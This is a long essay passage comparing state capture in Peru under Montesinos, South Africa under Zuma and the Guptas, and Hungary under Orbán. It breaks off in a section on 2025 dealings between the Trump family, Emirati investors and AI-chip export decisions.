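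The charge sheet described in IPS's *CORRUPTION-PERU* (2009) alleges that Montesinos had by then agreed to leave for Panama if President Fujimori paid him $1.5 million for each year of service. Montesinos testified that Fujimori gave him $15 million in cash.

The episode supports the claim that one independent channel can make bribing all the others useless, but it fits the bargaining argument less well. If any channel could ruin Montesinos, the small ones should have been able to demand large bribes too, yet he got Channel 13 to drop a popular critic in exchange for business help and favours in court. He seems to have based his bribes on audience size, and so overlooked how quickly a story could spread from a small channel.

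Canal N also had unusually strong material and aired it at a good time. In February 2000 *El Comercio* had accused Fujimori's coalition of forging more than a million signatures, but he stayed in office. In May a columnist, Fabián Salazar, said he had received recordings of Montesinos with the heads of the electoral authorities. Minutes after he called a colleague about them, four men came to his office, beat him, cut his wrist with a saw and set the office on fire. By September the economy had been weak for three years, and many Peruvians believed that Fujimori had rigged his re-election. That same year in Ukraine, an opposition politician released secret recordings of President Leonid Kuchma. Thousands protested, but Kuchma stayed in office.

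### What the prices leave out

The recordings cover only the meetings that Montesinos chose to film, and Congress has made public only a fraction of the more than 1,600 it holds. Many Peruvians believe that Fujimori took several hundred with him when he left Peru. The surviving figures also come from an election season, when television mattered more to the government than usual. Some rest on Montesinos's own word, and he exaggerated when he told an army general that each channel got $2 million a month.

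Montesinos also gave favours, which are harder to value than cash. One election judge negotiated jobs for his wife and son and an American education for his daughter. A bank refinanced about $13 million of debt for two channels after Montesinos offered to solve the banker's tax problem, and state advertising brought the media more money. The army does not appear in the table because he rewarded officers with promotions, which nobody can value in dollars. By 2000 his appointees held all 17 of the army's top posts, and 13 of them had been his classmates.

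The prices are also a poor guide to how strong a check could be. McMillan and Zoido call television the strongest check because Montesinos paid the most for it. But judges in provisional posts were cheap to bribe partly because Fujimori had already taken away their independence. Judges he could not dismiss might have asked for far more, or refused to be bribed.

### Prison and an uneven recovery

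About 1,600 people faced criminal charges, and investigators traced more than $200 million to Montesinos's foreign accounts. Venezuelan authorities arrested him in 2001, and he has been in prison ever since. His longest sentence, 25 years for murders by an army death squad, absorbed most of the others and ended in June 2026 (Infobae, *Vladimiro Montesinos cumplió su condena de 25 años*, 2026). Fujimori spent 16 years in prison for human-rights abuses. Courts also convicted him of corruption, and he received a disputed pardon in 2023 (Freitas, *Keiko Fujimori declared winner of razor-edge Peru election*, 2026).

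The press recovered quickly at first. Ivcher got his station back in December 2000. The owners of *El Comercio* and *La República*, two newspapers that Montesinos had never bought, later acquired both Canal N and Channel 4. That gave the most popular channel more reputable owners, but left one fewer independent owner to resist a future government. In 2011 the group was accused of dismissing journalists for not supporting the presidential candidacy of Fujimori's daughter Keiko, according to Media Ownership Monitor's *Canal N*.

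Congress became much harder to push aside. When President Pedro Castillo tried to dissolve it in 2022, as Fujimori had done thirty years earlier, it removed him and he went to jail. Peru has had so many presidents since 2016 that weak checks on presidents no longer look like its main problem. But bribery did not disappear. In recordings from 2021, Montesinos, speaking from prison, told a retired officer to arrange bribes for election judges so that they would declare Keiko Fujimori the winner (Buenos Aires Times, *Peru's 'Rasputin,' Vladimiro Montesinos, in spotlight for trying to influence vote*, 2021). She narrowly lost that election.

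She won the next election, in June 2026, by about 50,000 votes. Some of Montesinos's supporters were already promoting him as her adviser when his lawyers asked a court to merge his remaining sentences and free him. The prosecutors supported the request, but the judges refused it by two votes to one. La República's *Ex asesor presidencial Vladimiro Montesinos permanecerá en prisión hasta septiembre de 2037* (2026) gives his release date as 30 September 2037, when he will be 92.

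## South Africa, 2009 to 2018: a family, a president and the state companies

A commission of inquiry found that the Gupta brothers and their allies in South Africa's government influenced who held the important jobs, and so got help similar to what Montesinos got in Peru by bribing judges and legislators one at a time. The brothers, Ajay, Atul and Rajesh, had come from India and ran businesses ranging from computers to mining. They were close to Jacob Zuma, president from 2009 to 2018, whose son Duduzane was their business partner.

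Judge Raymond Zondo chaired the commission, which opened its hearings in August 2018 and delivered its reports in 2022. It concluded that a small group had conspired to redirect the state's resources for their own gain, largely through "strategic appointments and dismissals". According to the South African government's *State Capture Commission of Inquiry frequently asked questions*, the commission estimated that capture had tainted about R57 billion of public spending. More than 97% of this came from Transnet, the state rail and ports company, and Eskom, the state electricity company. The Guptas' network received at least R15 billion (about $1.2 billion, at roughly R12.3 to the dollar). The commission could recommend prosecutions but not convict anyone. Zuma and the Guptas deny all wrongdoing, according to TRT World's *UAE court rejects South Africa's plea to extradite Gupta brothers* (2023).

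### Control through appointments

An official who can lose his job for refusing is easy to control, as Peru's provisional judges were. The president chooses the minister of public enterprises, who has a large say in who sits on a state company's board, and the board approves the company's biggest contracts. An ally at the top can therefore put allies in many other posts.

In late 2010 Zuma replaced Barbara Hogan as minister of public enterprises with Malusi Gigaba. The State Capture Commission found that Zuma, Gigaba, a later minister, Lynne Brown, and leaders of the governing African National Congress (ANC) had backed Gupta allies for Transnet's board and top jobs, the Mail & Guardian reported. One of these executives, Siyabonga Gama, was dismissed from Transnet, reinstated and later appointed chief executive, according to the commission's *Part II Vol.1*. Zondo called Zuma's version of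 events a "complete fabrication" and found a reasonable suspicion of corruption in the reinstatement, according to Daily Maverick (2022).

Vytjie Mentor, an ANC member of parliament, told the commission that in October 2010 Ajay Gupta offered her Hogan's ministry if she would close South African Airways' route to India, which a partner of the Guptas could then take over. She said that when she asked how he could offer such a post, he answered, "We usually do." Gupta denied this in affidavits but would not testify, and Zuma's office said he did not remember her. The State Capture Commission's *Part VI Vol. 3* shows that she withdrew several details of her evidence, and that airline records cast doubt on whether she had flown to Johannesburg that day. Her account alone is weak evidence that the family handed out ministries. The evidence about Transnet is much stronger because it includes contracts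 and bank records.

The commission also examined Zuma's removal of Mxolisi Nxasana, the head of the National Prosecuting Authority, and the decline of the revenue service, which lost much of its ability to investigate in a reorganisation that the consultancy Bain & Company had advised on. Weakening these institutions makes other officials cheaper to bribe, as bribing the prosecutor first did in the earlier example.

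### How 1,064 locomotives came to cost R54.5 billion

Transnet's purchase of 1,064 locomotives was the largest of the tainted contracts. Paul Holden, an investigator who testified about the payments, set out the decisions behind it. Holden, in *Zondo at your Fingertips*, gives this sequence:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | A business case puts the cost at R38.1 billion, including hedging, which is protection against currency movements |
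| July 2012 | The board agrees to invite bids, although it has not yet approved the business case |
| 25 April 2013 | The board approves the business case at R38.6 billion |
| 30 April 2013 | An employee edits the document to say that the R38.6 billion excludes hedging and price increases |
| 3 August 2013 | Gigaba approves the purchase |
| March 2014 | Transnet signs with China South Rail (359 locomotives), China North Rail (232), Bombardier (240) and General Electric (233) |
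| May 2014 | The board approves a new total of R54.5 billion |

The edit of 30 April made the later increase of R15.9 billion look like the cost of items the original budget had left out. The employee, Yusuf Mohamed, admitted making the change and said Anoj Singh, the chief financial officer, had told him to make the document match the board's resolution. The commission suspected that somebody had altered the resolution too. An actuary recalculated the budget, and the commission said his figures left no doubt that the original price had already included hedging. Gama told the commission there was nothing wrong with the increase, according to Corruption Watch's *Zondo commission* (2021).

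The two Chinese manufacturers, which later merged as CRRC, had signed "business development agreements" with companies linked to the Guptas or owned by their associate Salim Essa. On the 359 electric locomotives, the manufacturer promised 21% of the contract's value. At first the money went to two companies controlled by an Indian metal trader, which were to keep 15% as a laundering fee and pass on the rest. For every R100 that Transnet paid, R21 went to the launderers, who kept R3.15 and owed the Guptas R17.85. Hiding the money therefore cost 15% of it, much less than the half assumed in the earlier example of the price of silence.

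By 2014 the Guptas had fallen out with the metal trader. CRRC then paid more than $150 million directly to two Hong Kong companies whose only director was Essa. The partners had kept a spreadsheet of what the manufacturers had paid and still owed, which helped them check on each other and later helped investigators when the family's emails leaked.

Holden traced payments of about $276 million, or R3.4 billion. He inferred another R3.8 billion from the agreements but lacked the bank records to confirm it. His total of R7.2 billion also includes two smaller orders, for 95 and 100 locomotives. It equals 27% of the R26.2 billion that he says Transnet paid the Chinese manufacturers, though the agreements promised the Guptas only 20% to 21%. Either the total is too high or the two figures cover different things. Even R7.2 billion is less than half of the price increase, so if the whole increase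 was unjustified, the public lost far more than the Guptas gained.

The commission found reasonable grounds to believe that Essa, Gama, Singh and Brian Molefe, then Transnet's chief executive, had received corrupt payments. Freight News reports that prosecutors have charged Molefe, Singh and others with fraud, corruption and money laundering.

A state company that challenges a corrupt contract may still need the supplier's help for years. Transnet had accepted only 525 of the locomotives by early 2019. In March 2021 it asked the High Court to set the contracts aside, and CRRC stopped delivering locomotives and spare parts. Daily Investor reported that by 2023 the shortage of parts had put much of the new fleet out of service.

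### Eskom and the Optimum coal mine

Eskom's dealings with the Guptas also benefited the president's family. Tegeta, a Gupta mining company, wanted to buy the owner of the Optimum coal mine from the commodities group Glencore for R2.15 billion. Duduzane Zuma indirectly held about 13% of Tegeta, through his 45% share of a company that owned 28.53% of it. On 11 April 2016 Tegeta told the administrators of the business that it was R600 million short. Eskom's board held an urgent meeting that day and approved an advance payment of R659 million for coal, as Miningmx's *Tegeta coal prepayment “amounts to fraud”, says Public Protector* recounts.

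Tegeta spent the whole advance on the purchase, according to findings reported in Engineering News' *Sole purpose of Eskom contract was to fund Tegeta*. Eskom had also approved an earlier prepayment of R1.68 billion, supposedly to secure its coal supply. Zondo called this a ruse to help Tegeta win the mine, according to Corruption Watch's *Zondo final report* (2022). The commission concluded that the proceeds of crime had paid for almost the entire acquisition.

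### The firms that helped

Reputable advisers could make a bad contract look properly reviewed. Business Day (2022) reported that the American consultancy McKinsey began work on the locomotives in 2012, two years before Transnet signed the contracts for that work, and that the financial firm Regiments Capital joined without tendering. Creamer Media (2019) reported that a witness told the commission that the advisory contract had grown from R35 million to about R280 million and that Regiments had gained most from the increase.

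By March 2025 the state had obtained R1.12 billion from McKinsey, R1.16 billion from the software company SAP and R2.55 billion from the engineering company ABB, according to SAnews' *Significant progress made in implementing State Capture Commission recommendations* (2025). In agreements with American prosecutors, all three companies accepted responsibility for the bribery of South African officials. The Treasury banned Bain from state business for ten years from September 2022. KPMG, which had audited Gupta companies, apologised in 2017, and its senior South African executives resigned.

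The Hong Kong companies received CRRC's money through accounts at HSBC, whose records later helped to prove the payments. South Africa's four large banks, however, closed the Gupta companies' accounts in 2016. They probably had more to lose from foreign regulators and partner banks than the family could have offered them.

### What broke the coalition

Thuli Madonsela was the first official to document the scheme in detail. She was the Public Protector, an ombudsman who investigates misconduct in government. Her seven-year term was not renewable, so Zuma could not tempt her with reappointment, and he could not dismiss her without a two-thirds vote in the National Assembly. Her office released the report, *State of Capture*, in November 2016 after a court ordered it to (Fin24, 2016).

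Madonsela lacked the time and money to complete the investigation, so she instructed Zuma to appoint a commission of inquiry led by a judge whom the chief justice would choose. This kept Zuma, who was under suspicion, from picking his own investigator. The High Court ruled that her instruction was binding.

In 2017 journalists obtained a huge collection of emails from inside the Gupta businesses, much as one of Montesinos's recordings had leaked. The Guptas had founded a newspaper and a television channel but did not control the rest of the press. amaBhungane, one of the outlets that published the emails, was a non-profit funded by donations, so the government could not punish it by withdrawing advertising.

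None of this removed Zuma from office while the ANC's majority in Parliament protected him. In December 2017 party delegates narrowly chose Cyril Ramaphosa as leader over Zuma's preferred candidate. Zuma's circle had many allies in the party but could not secure a majority among several thousand delegates voting in secret, some of whom may have feared that the scandal would lose the ANC votes. Zuma appointed the Zondo Commission in January 2018, and in February the party forced him to resign as president. The Guptas left the country. Relying on one party had made the other checks easier to control, but it also meant Zuma lost much of his protection at once when he lost the party leadership.

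It is hard to know whether the party would have acted without the earlier revelations. Those came from the Public Protector, the judges, the journalists and the bankers, whom the president could not easily dismiss or promote. The ministers and directors who failed to stop the contracts, by contrast, depended on him or his allies.

### Changes to appointments, procurement and whistleblowing

The commission wanted an independent committee to recommend directors and senior executives for state companies after a public process, so that a minister could no longer fill a board with allies. It also proposed a separate agency to fight corruption in procurement. It recommended protecting whistleblowers from retaliation and giving them a share of any money recovered, a form of reward discussed in a later section.

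Parliament has passed several laws in response. A 2024 procurement act replaces fragmented older rules. Companies are now liable if they fail to prevent corruption by people acting for them, and it is a crime to give money to a party in expectation of contracts or influence. The Investigating Directorate Against Corruption, a unit of the prosecution service, became permanent in August 2024. But by July 2025 the government had not finished its bills on whistleblowers and state enterprises. These bills bear most directly on how the commission got its evidence and how the Guptas gained influence.

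### Money recovered and cases unfinished

The government's progress report covers 218 recommendations for criminal investigation. By March 2025, prosecutors had finalised 21% of these or enrolled them for trial. Just over half were under active investigation, and four cases had ended in guilty verdicts. SAnews' *Minister details government action on Zondo Commission recommendations* (2025) reports that Justice Minister Mmamoloko Kubayi rejected the accusation that the government was reluctant to act.

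The progress report puts recoveries at nearly R11 billion, with another R10.6 billion in assets frozen. The recoveries are less than a fifth of the R57 billion of tainted spending, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because some of that spending bought usable goods. They are about 73% of what the Guptas' network is thought to have received. But some 44% of the recoveries came from settlements with McKinsey, SAP and ABB, so the total is a poor measure of how much the state has taken back from the Guptas themselves. Official figures also differ. The progress report credits the Asset Forfeiture Unit with recovering R8 billion, but less than two months later Kubayi put the unit's figure at R3.9 billion.

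Critics care more about who has escaped punishment. Daily Maverick's *State Capture and the failure to implement the Zondo Commission’s recommendations* (2025), by Letlhogonolo Letshele for the campaign group Open Secrets, argued that no high-profile politician or corporation had been successfully prosecuted. Both readings can be true, since prosecutors can open many cases without convicting the people who mattered most. By 2025, Gama and Molefe were members of parliament for uMkhonto weSizwe, the party Zuma now leads, and Gigaba sat for the ANC. Daily Maverick's *Unaccountable 00047* (2026) reported that Essa was still in Dubai in May 2026 and that nobody had charged him over any of the commission's findings.

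Police in the United Arab Emirates arrested Atul and Rajesh Gupta in June 2022, but a Dubai court refused to extradite them in February 2023. It found that the UAE could prosecute the money-laundering charge itself and that South Africa's arrest warrant for fraud had been cancelled. South African officials learned of the decision almost two months later. By September 2026 the South African government believed the brothers were in India, and Interpol's notices seeking their arrest were still active (Daily Maverick, *SA’s Gupta extradition flop now dulls UAE’s shiny approach to catching global*, 2026). Andrea Johnson, who had led the anti-corruption directorate, resigned in 2026 amid accusations that a criminal cartel had infiltrated law enforcement. In July South Africa's foreign minister ordered an inquiry after the country's envoy to India attended an event with Zuma and Ajay Gupta (De Waal,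 *Lamola orders probe after SA diplomat joins Zuma’s India reunion with fugitive*, 2026).

In late October 2026 prosecutors brought one of the oldest cases back to court after winning an appeal. In 2011 the Free State province's agriculture department had hired a company called Nulane without competitive bidding to do a R24.9 million study. Nulane paid the accounting firm Deloitte R1.5 million to do the work, according to Patel (2026), in *Nulane corruption case revived*. The contract was worth less than 0.2% of the R15 billion that the commission traced to the Guptas' network.

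## Hungary, 2010 to 2026: capture by lawful means

Hungarian Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, could usually change the rules, whereas the Guptas' allies in South Africa had to falsify a budget and bend procurement rules. Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic partner, KDNP, won 68% of the seats in parliament in 2010. Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and two-thirds of its members can amend the constitution, so the two parties needed nobody else's consent. They won about two-thirds of the seats again in 2014, 2018 and 2022.

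### Rewriting the rules and filling the posts

A new constitution took effect in January 2012. Fidesz also rewrote the electoral law and redrew the constituencies. Under the new law, 106 of the 199 members of parliament represent single-member constituencies, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and the other 93 come from party lists. Such a system gives the leading party a much larger share of the seats than of the vote. In 2022 Fidesz won 54% of the list vote and 68% of the seats.

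Parliament also chooses the people who are supposed to restrain the government. In 2011 it cut short the term of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka, whom DW describes as a staunch critic of Orbán. In June 2025 it filled three vacancies on the Constitutional Court. Portfolio's *Hungarian MPs elect new Constitutional Court President, Prosecutor General* (2025) reports that two of the candidates came from Fidesz. One of them, Péter Polt, who had been chief prosecutor for many years, became the court's president. bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* reports that critics widely accuse him of sabotaging investigations into people close to Fidesz. His former cabinet chief, Gábor Bálint Nagy, became prosecutor general for a nine-year term.

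A long term in office normally protects an official's independence, as it did for South Africa's Public Protector. But a party that fills every post with its own people can keep their help after it loses an election, because long terms protect them too.

Fidesz had similar control over the media. It passed a new media law in 2010, and Telex's *Hungarian Parliament adopts media law, effectively abolishing current public media* (2026) refers to leaked documents showing how Orbán's circle dictated the news at the state news agency. In its last years in power, Fidesz also created a Sovereignty Protection Office, which targeted journalists, academics and civic groups that received foreign money, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026).

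With this much control, a government has little need for bribes. It can award a contract to a friend's company under rules its majority wrote, and a prosecutor chosen by the same majority decides whether to investigate. Lawful favours are also a much cheaper way to buy silence than bribes, and Orbán's costs were probably even lower because many of the officials were already on his side.

### Contracts for allied firms

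The longest data series on Hungarian contracts comes from the Corruption Research Center Budapest (CRCB), which relies on donations from Hungarian citizens and companies. CRCB's *Corruption Risk in Hungarian Public Procurement* (2026) covers 1999 to 2025 and follows companies linked to 13 people, including Orbán's son-in-law, István Tiborcz, and his childhood friend Lőrinc Mészáros. It measures corruption risk by the share of contracts that received only one bid.

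Before Orbán took office, the companies on the list won contracts about as often as other firms and faced about as much competition. Afterwards they won more often and faced less competition. By 2025 they were the only bidder for 71% of the contracts they won, compared with 29% for other Hungarian companies. They were the only bidder for more than 90% of the contracts they won from state bodies and state-owned companies.

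The comparison of success rates is weaker than it looks. CRCB drew up its first list in 2017 and expanded it in 2022 and 2025, when it was already clear who had done well, and a list of known winners will show a high success rate. This selection explains less of the gap in single bids, since a company can win many contracts against real competition. The report is also openly hostile to Orbán, and CRCB published it two days before the 2026 election.

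The most extreme case is Gyula Balásy, whose companies designed the government's publicity campaigns for the National Communication Office. A typical firm without political ties won about six contracts for every ten it lost. In 2024 Balásy's companies won 140 of the office's contracts for every one they lost.

CRCB also estimates that EU taxpayers contributed between €3.6 billion and €6.2 billion to Orbán's system from 2011 to 2025. It assumed that contracts without competition, or with an allied winner, cost 20% to 40% more than the market price. This assumption came from interviews with municipal experts, who reported even larger overcharges in towns where the opposition had replaced Fidesz. The estimate therefore depends on the reliability of the interviews, whereas the single-bid rates are measurements. If the true overcharge was 10%, the same method would give about €2 billion.

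### Simicska and the price of state advertising

In return, allied owners could give the government favourable coverage. Until 2015 the most important of them was Lajos Simicska, Orbán's college roommate, who had run the tax authority for part of Orbán's first government (1998–2002). His business group owned the main right-wing daily, *Magyar Nemzet*, and bought several billboard companies in 2009. A close business partner bought the free newspaper *Metropol* in 2011.

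*Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs 2017), a working paper that *Econometrica* published in revised form in 2021, tested whether the state was paying these outlets through advertising. It used monthly data from 1994 to 2016 to compare advertising by state-owned firms, such as the national lottery, with advertising by private firms. If *Magyar Nemzet* had simply become a better place to advertise, private firms should have moved their advertising there too.

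| Event | Share of state-owned firms' advertising | Private firms |
|---|---|---|
| Orbán returns to power, 2010: *Magyar Nemzet*'s share of the two main political dailies | From 43% to as much as 91% | Followed circulation |
| Simicska's partner buys *Metropol*, 2011: its share of daily newspapers | From about 20% to 50% in one month | Hardly changed |
| Orbán returns to power, 2010: Simicska's share of billboards | From under 30% to as much as 93% | Stayed under 30% |
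| Simicska breaks with Orbán, 2015: his two newspapers' share | From over 60% to under 20% | Did not change |

The comparison rules out most innocent explanations. The readers of a newspaper handed out in the underground do not change in a month. Shared convictions might explain why a conservative government advertises in a conservative newspaper, but not its choice of billboards, which have no editorial line. Simicska does not seem to have been giving the government a discount either, because the average annual profit of *Magyar Nemzet*'s publisher roughly tripled after 2010.

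Szeidl and Szucs then counted articles about scandals over public money to see whether outlets returned the favour. Before the break, the share of articles about these scandals was 1.1 percentage points lower in *Magyar Nemzet* than in the main left-wing daily. After the break, the gap almost closed. In 2016 a group connected to a cousin of György Matolcsy, the central bank's governor, bought the news site Origo. State-owned firms then shifted their advertising sharply towards it, and its coverage of corruption fell by 1.65 percentage points relative to its main rival's. That is a large drop, because even critical outlets seldom gave corruption more than a few per cent of their articles.

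Simicska's billboards also seem to have helped Fidesz campaign. In the 2010 and 2014 elections, the share of billboard advertising placed with his companies was 31 percentage points higher for Fidesz than for private firms, and 22 points lower for other parties than for private firms. Szeidl and Szucs infer that the companies gave Fidesz discounts and rationed space for its rivals, but they had no access to the prices each party paid.

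Szeidl and Szucs (2021) use a statistical model to separate media owners' convictions from the exchange of favours, and find that both affected coverage. They add that the two are connected, because state advertising makes owning media more profitable for investors friendly to the government. These mixed motives would make a quid pro quo hard to prove in court.

### From Simicska to Mészáros

Simicska's quarrel with Orbán became public in February 2015. Several leading journalists resigned from *Magyar Nemzet* on the same day, and Simicska insulted the prime minister in interviews. The state had begun moving its advertising away from his newspapers a few months earlier, and it soon withdrew most of the rest.

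Orbán had just won another two-thirds majority, and Szeidl and Szucs suggest that he may have used his new strength to push out a partner who had become too powerful. If so, Simicska faced the same commitment problem as Russia's oligarchs. But Orbán could end their bargain without arresting anyone, because state firms were free to take their advertising elsewhere. Simicska kept his newspapers and could now attack the government in them, but he had lost much of the income that supported them.

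After the break, several investors with no business ties to each other came to own the friendly media. A government commissioner bought TV2, one of the two main commercial television channels, and a former editor of *Magyar Nemzet* started a new daily. Mészáros, who was mayor of the village where Orbán has a weekend home, bought several local newspapers. By 2016 the new group of outlets took 42% of private television advertising and about a quarter of the print and online markets.

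The new owners had much less power over Orbán than Simicska had. Simicska had controlled most of the friendly media, so losing him was damaging. Orbán could easily replace any one of several smaller owners, much as Montesinos could replace a Peruvian legislator who asked for too much.

Mészáros, a former gas fitter, became the richest man in Hungary, and Átlátszó's *How to waste public funds* attributes his fortune to a long run of successful public tenders. Transparency International Hungary's *Tender Champions 2022* (2023) calculated that companies linked to him had won 8.9% of the total value of public procurement over three years. The share for László Szíjj, another politically connected businessman, was 6.6%. If Mészáros's companies depended heavily on these contracts, he had far more to lose from a quarrel than Orbán did. This is an inference from their positions, because the two men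 never fell out in public.

### Orbán's defence

Orbán has repeatedly denied accusations of corruption, according to Investor.bg's *Унгария създава агенция за възстановяване на изгубени активи от ерата на Орбан*. His side could point to four consecutive election victories, and a party with that much support has a democratic claim to change the law. His government also argued that foreign companies had bought too much of the economy after communism and that Hungary needed strong domestic owners. It said the allied firms had won their contracts lawfully.

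The election victories are the strongest part of this defence. State advertising and pro-government billboards tilted the contest towards Fidesz, but more than half of those who voted in 2022 chose the party, and nobody has shown that advertising alone produced that result.

CRCB (2024) found that firms linked to Fidesz had consistently better odds of winning contracts than Hungarian firms with no such ties. The argument for national ownership might justify preferring a Hungarian builder to an Austrian one, but it doesn't explain this gap among Hungarian firms.

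Many of the contracts may well have been lawful. But when there is only one bidder, following the procedure is weak evidence that the public paid a fair price. The party that benefited had also chosen the officials who would have had to challenge the contracts.

### What the EU's money could change

The EU had unusual power over this system because it paid for so much of it. CRCB's *Corruption risk and the crony system in Hungary* (2022) found that EU money financed between 50% and 80% of public contracts from 2008 to 2015, but less than a third by 2019–2021. Since 2021, a rule has let the EU withhold money when weaknesses in a country's rule of law put the EU budget at risk. According to Arab News' *Hungary’s Magyar vows accountability for Orbán era while holding firm on migration*, the EU began withholding billions from Hungary that year over corruption and democratic decline.

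At first the pressure seems to have improved how the government awarded contracts, but only those the EU funded. According to CRCB (2023), the single-bid rate for EU-funded contracts fell below 10% in October 2022 and continued to fall in 2023, while the rate for nationally funded contracts rose. In 2023, firms linked to Orbán's circle were the only bidder for about 3% of the EU-funded contracts they won and for 70% of the nationally funded ones.

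The improvement did not last, either, and in 2024 the allied firms' single-bid rate on EU-funded contracts jumped to 50%. Some of these swings may come from small numbers of contracts. CRCB still thinks the freeze did deeper damage to the system, because several state bodies distanced themselves from the system after 2023 as money ran short. The value of the contracts that allied firms won also fell in 2025.

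### How Fidesz lost

Péter Magyar, who defeated Orbán, came from the governing elite. His former wife, Judit Varga, had been Orbán's justice minister. In 2024 Magyar published a recording in which she said officials had tried to doctor documents in a bribery case, according to LB.ua's *Прокуратура Угорщини закрила справу про втручання уряду у слідство щодо хабарництва* (2024). Prosecutors found no sign of a crime and closed their inquiry that June. By then, large crowds had demanded Orbán's resignation, and Magyar's party, Tisza, had won about 30% of the vote in the European election. A friendly prosecutor could keep the case out of court, but dropping it gave Magyar another grievance to campaign on.

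On 12 April 2026, with turnout at 79%, Tisza won 53% of the list vote and 141 of the 199 seats. Fidesz fell from 135 seats to 52. Tisza won six more seats than Fidesz had in 2022, with a slightly smaller share of the vote. Fidesz wrote the electoral law, which favours whichever party comes first, and this was the first election under it that Fidesz lost.

The government had spent heavily on the campaign. The National Communication Office awarded contracts worth €683 million in 2024 and €742 million in 2025, both exceptionally high totals. Фокус's *Венгерская полиция арестовала активы медиамагната из окружения Орбана* (2026) reports that Balásy's firms designed a campaign presenting the election as a choice between war and peace. Fidesz might have lost by even more without it. It is hard to say how much the recording, the frozen EU money or fatigue after 16 years contributed to the defeat.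 But Orbán's advantages had always depended on finishing first. He had made it harder, though not impossible, for an opponent to win, and an opponent who did win would get a two-thirds majority.

### What Tisza has done with the same majority

Magyar took office on 9 May. On 15 June parliament passed a constitutional amendment limiting prime ministers to eight years in office, which bars Orbán from returning to the post and also applies to Magyar. The same amendment, according to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament adopts amendment to Fundamental Law* (2026), prepared the way for dissolving a group of foundations that manage public assets. At the end of June parliament abolished the Sovereignty Protection Office.

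A new media law ended the terms of the media regulator's members and reorganised public broadcasting. According to Infostart's *Megszavazta az Országgyűlés* (2026), a board of nine will oversee the public media. The governing parties, opposition parties and professional organisations each nominate three members, so the government needs at least two of the professional members for a majority. Parliament passed the law 11 days after receiving the bill. The International Press Institute's *Hungary* (2026) called the law an important first step. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Hungary's initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed* (2026) warned that journalists' better access to officials still depended on political goodwill.

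Parliament made its most disputed change on 13 July, when it amended the constitution again to end the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had chosen. The amendment also set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removed Polt. Nagy resigned as prosecutor general soon afterwards. In August parliament elected a new president, Baka, whose term at the Supreme Court Fidesz had cut short.

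Orbán called the result tyranny. The think tank OSW reports that critics fear a majority able to dismiss a president this way could also shorten the terms of prosecutors and judges. Magyar's supporters can answer that officials chosen to protect the old government would have blocked any attempt to hold it to account. Both arguments have merit. The limit on prime ministers and the mixed media board restrain Tisza as well as Fidesz, but removing Sulyok restrained no one and set a precedent for the next party with two-thirds of the seats.

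The new National Asset Recovery and Protection Office raises a similar doubt. Investor.bg reports that it can investigate and prosecute, take over other agencies' corruption cases, temporarily take control of companies and impose fines of up to 5 billion forints ($16 million) for obstruction. In most European countries several bodies share these powers. Combining them should speed up complicated cases, but a future government would have only one office to capture. Magyar has applied to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which Orbán had always refused to do. The European office investigates crimes involving EU funds, and a Hungarian majority could not replace its prosecutors on its own. In May the EU announced that it would release €16.4 billion of frozen money.

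The first large cases mostly concern former officials. Police detained Miklós Seszták, a former development minister, in September over the purchase of buses between 2015 and 2018. According to Mondo's *Mađar*, prosecutors suspect that he and the former head of the state's asset management company received more than 11 billion forints (about €30 million) through an intermediary. In November investigators found nearly 6.5 billion forints in cash, some of it buried in forests. Seszták denies any crime, and his lawyer denies that the cash belongs to Seszták. Matolcsy, the former central bank governor, has been in custody since October on suspicion of fraud and other abuses, which he also denies. ČT24's *„Hotovost zakopaná v lesích.“ Maďarské úřady při vyšetřování exministra zabavily miliony* reports that Orbán called it political revenge when the authorities detained his brother Áron in a migrant-smuggling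 case.

The businessmen may be harder to pursue. Buried cash looks like ordinary bribery, which prosecutors know how to prove. But a company that made the only bid, won at a high price and later bought a newspaper may not have broken any law, and in that case the state has no obvious right to recover the money. Police froze accounts belonging to Balásy's companies in the spring, on suspicion of misappropriation and money laundering. He denied doing anything illegal but offered to give the companies to the state.

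## United States, 2025 and 2026: the White House and the AI and chip industry

The American dealings are much newer than those in Hungary, where researchers could compare 27 years of public contracts. Most of the evidence comes from journalists, financial disclosures and testimony. When Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, AI companies around the world were competing for advanced chips. The American firm Nvidia supplies most of these chips, and the US Commerce Department decides which foreign buyers may have the best ones. An export licence can be worth billions of dollars to the company that receives it.

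### World Liberty Financial and the Emirati chips

Trump and his sons announced a cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, in September 2024. Their co-founders included Steve Witkoff, whom Trump soon named his envoy to the Middle East. By the end of October the company had sold $2.7 million of its coins, against a goal of $300 million. After Trump won the election, total sales rose above $550 million, according to the articles collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times*.

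On 16 January 2025 Trump's son Eric signed an agreement under which Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi investment vehicle, would pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty. Aryam's backer was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president. He also chairs G42, an Emirati AI company that wanted American chips. The Wall Street Journal uncovered the deal a year later, and World Liberty confirmed it to Weiss (2026), in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*. According to the Journal's figures, cited in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business*, $187 million of the first $250 million payment went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million went to entities tied to Witkoff's family.

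Another of Tahnoon's firms, MGX, then invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid in USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin. A stablecoin is a digital coin that its issuer promises to redeem for a dollar. Until then, the issuer holds the buyer's dollar and keeps the interest. At a yield of 4%, $2 billion earns $80 million a year, and Bloomberg estimated that about $30 million of this would go to the Trump family. World Liberty could profit for as long as Binance held the coins, even though MGX had invested in Binance and given World Liberty nothing directly.

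The main dates, with the government's decisions among them, were these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Aryam agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office |
| 31 March 2025 | A Treasury committee clears G42's investment in Cerebras, an American chip company |
| Early May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX will pay for its Binance stake in USD1 |
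| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department withdraws a Biden-era rule that capped chip exports to the UAE and many other countries |
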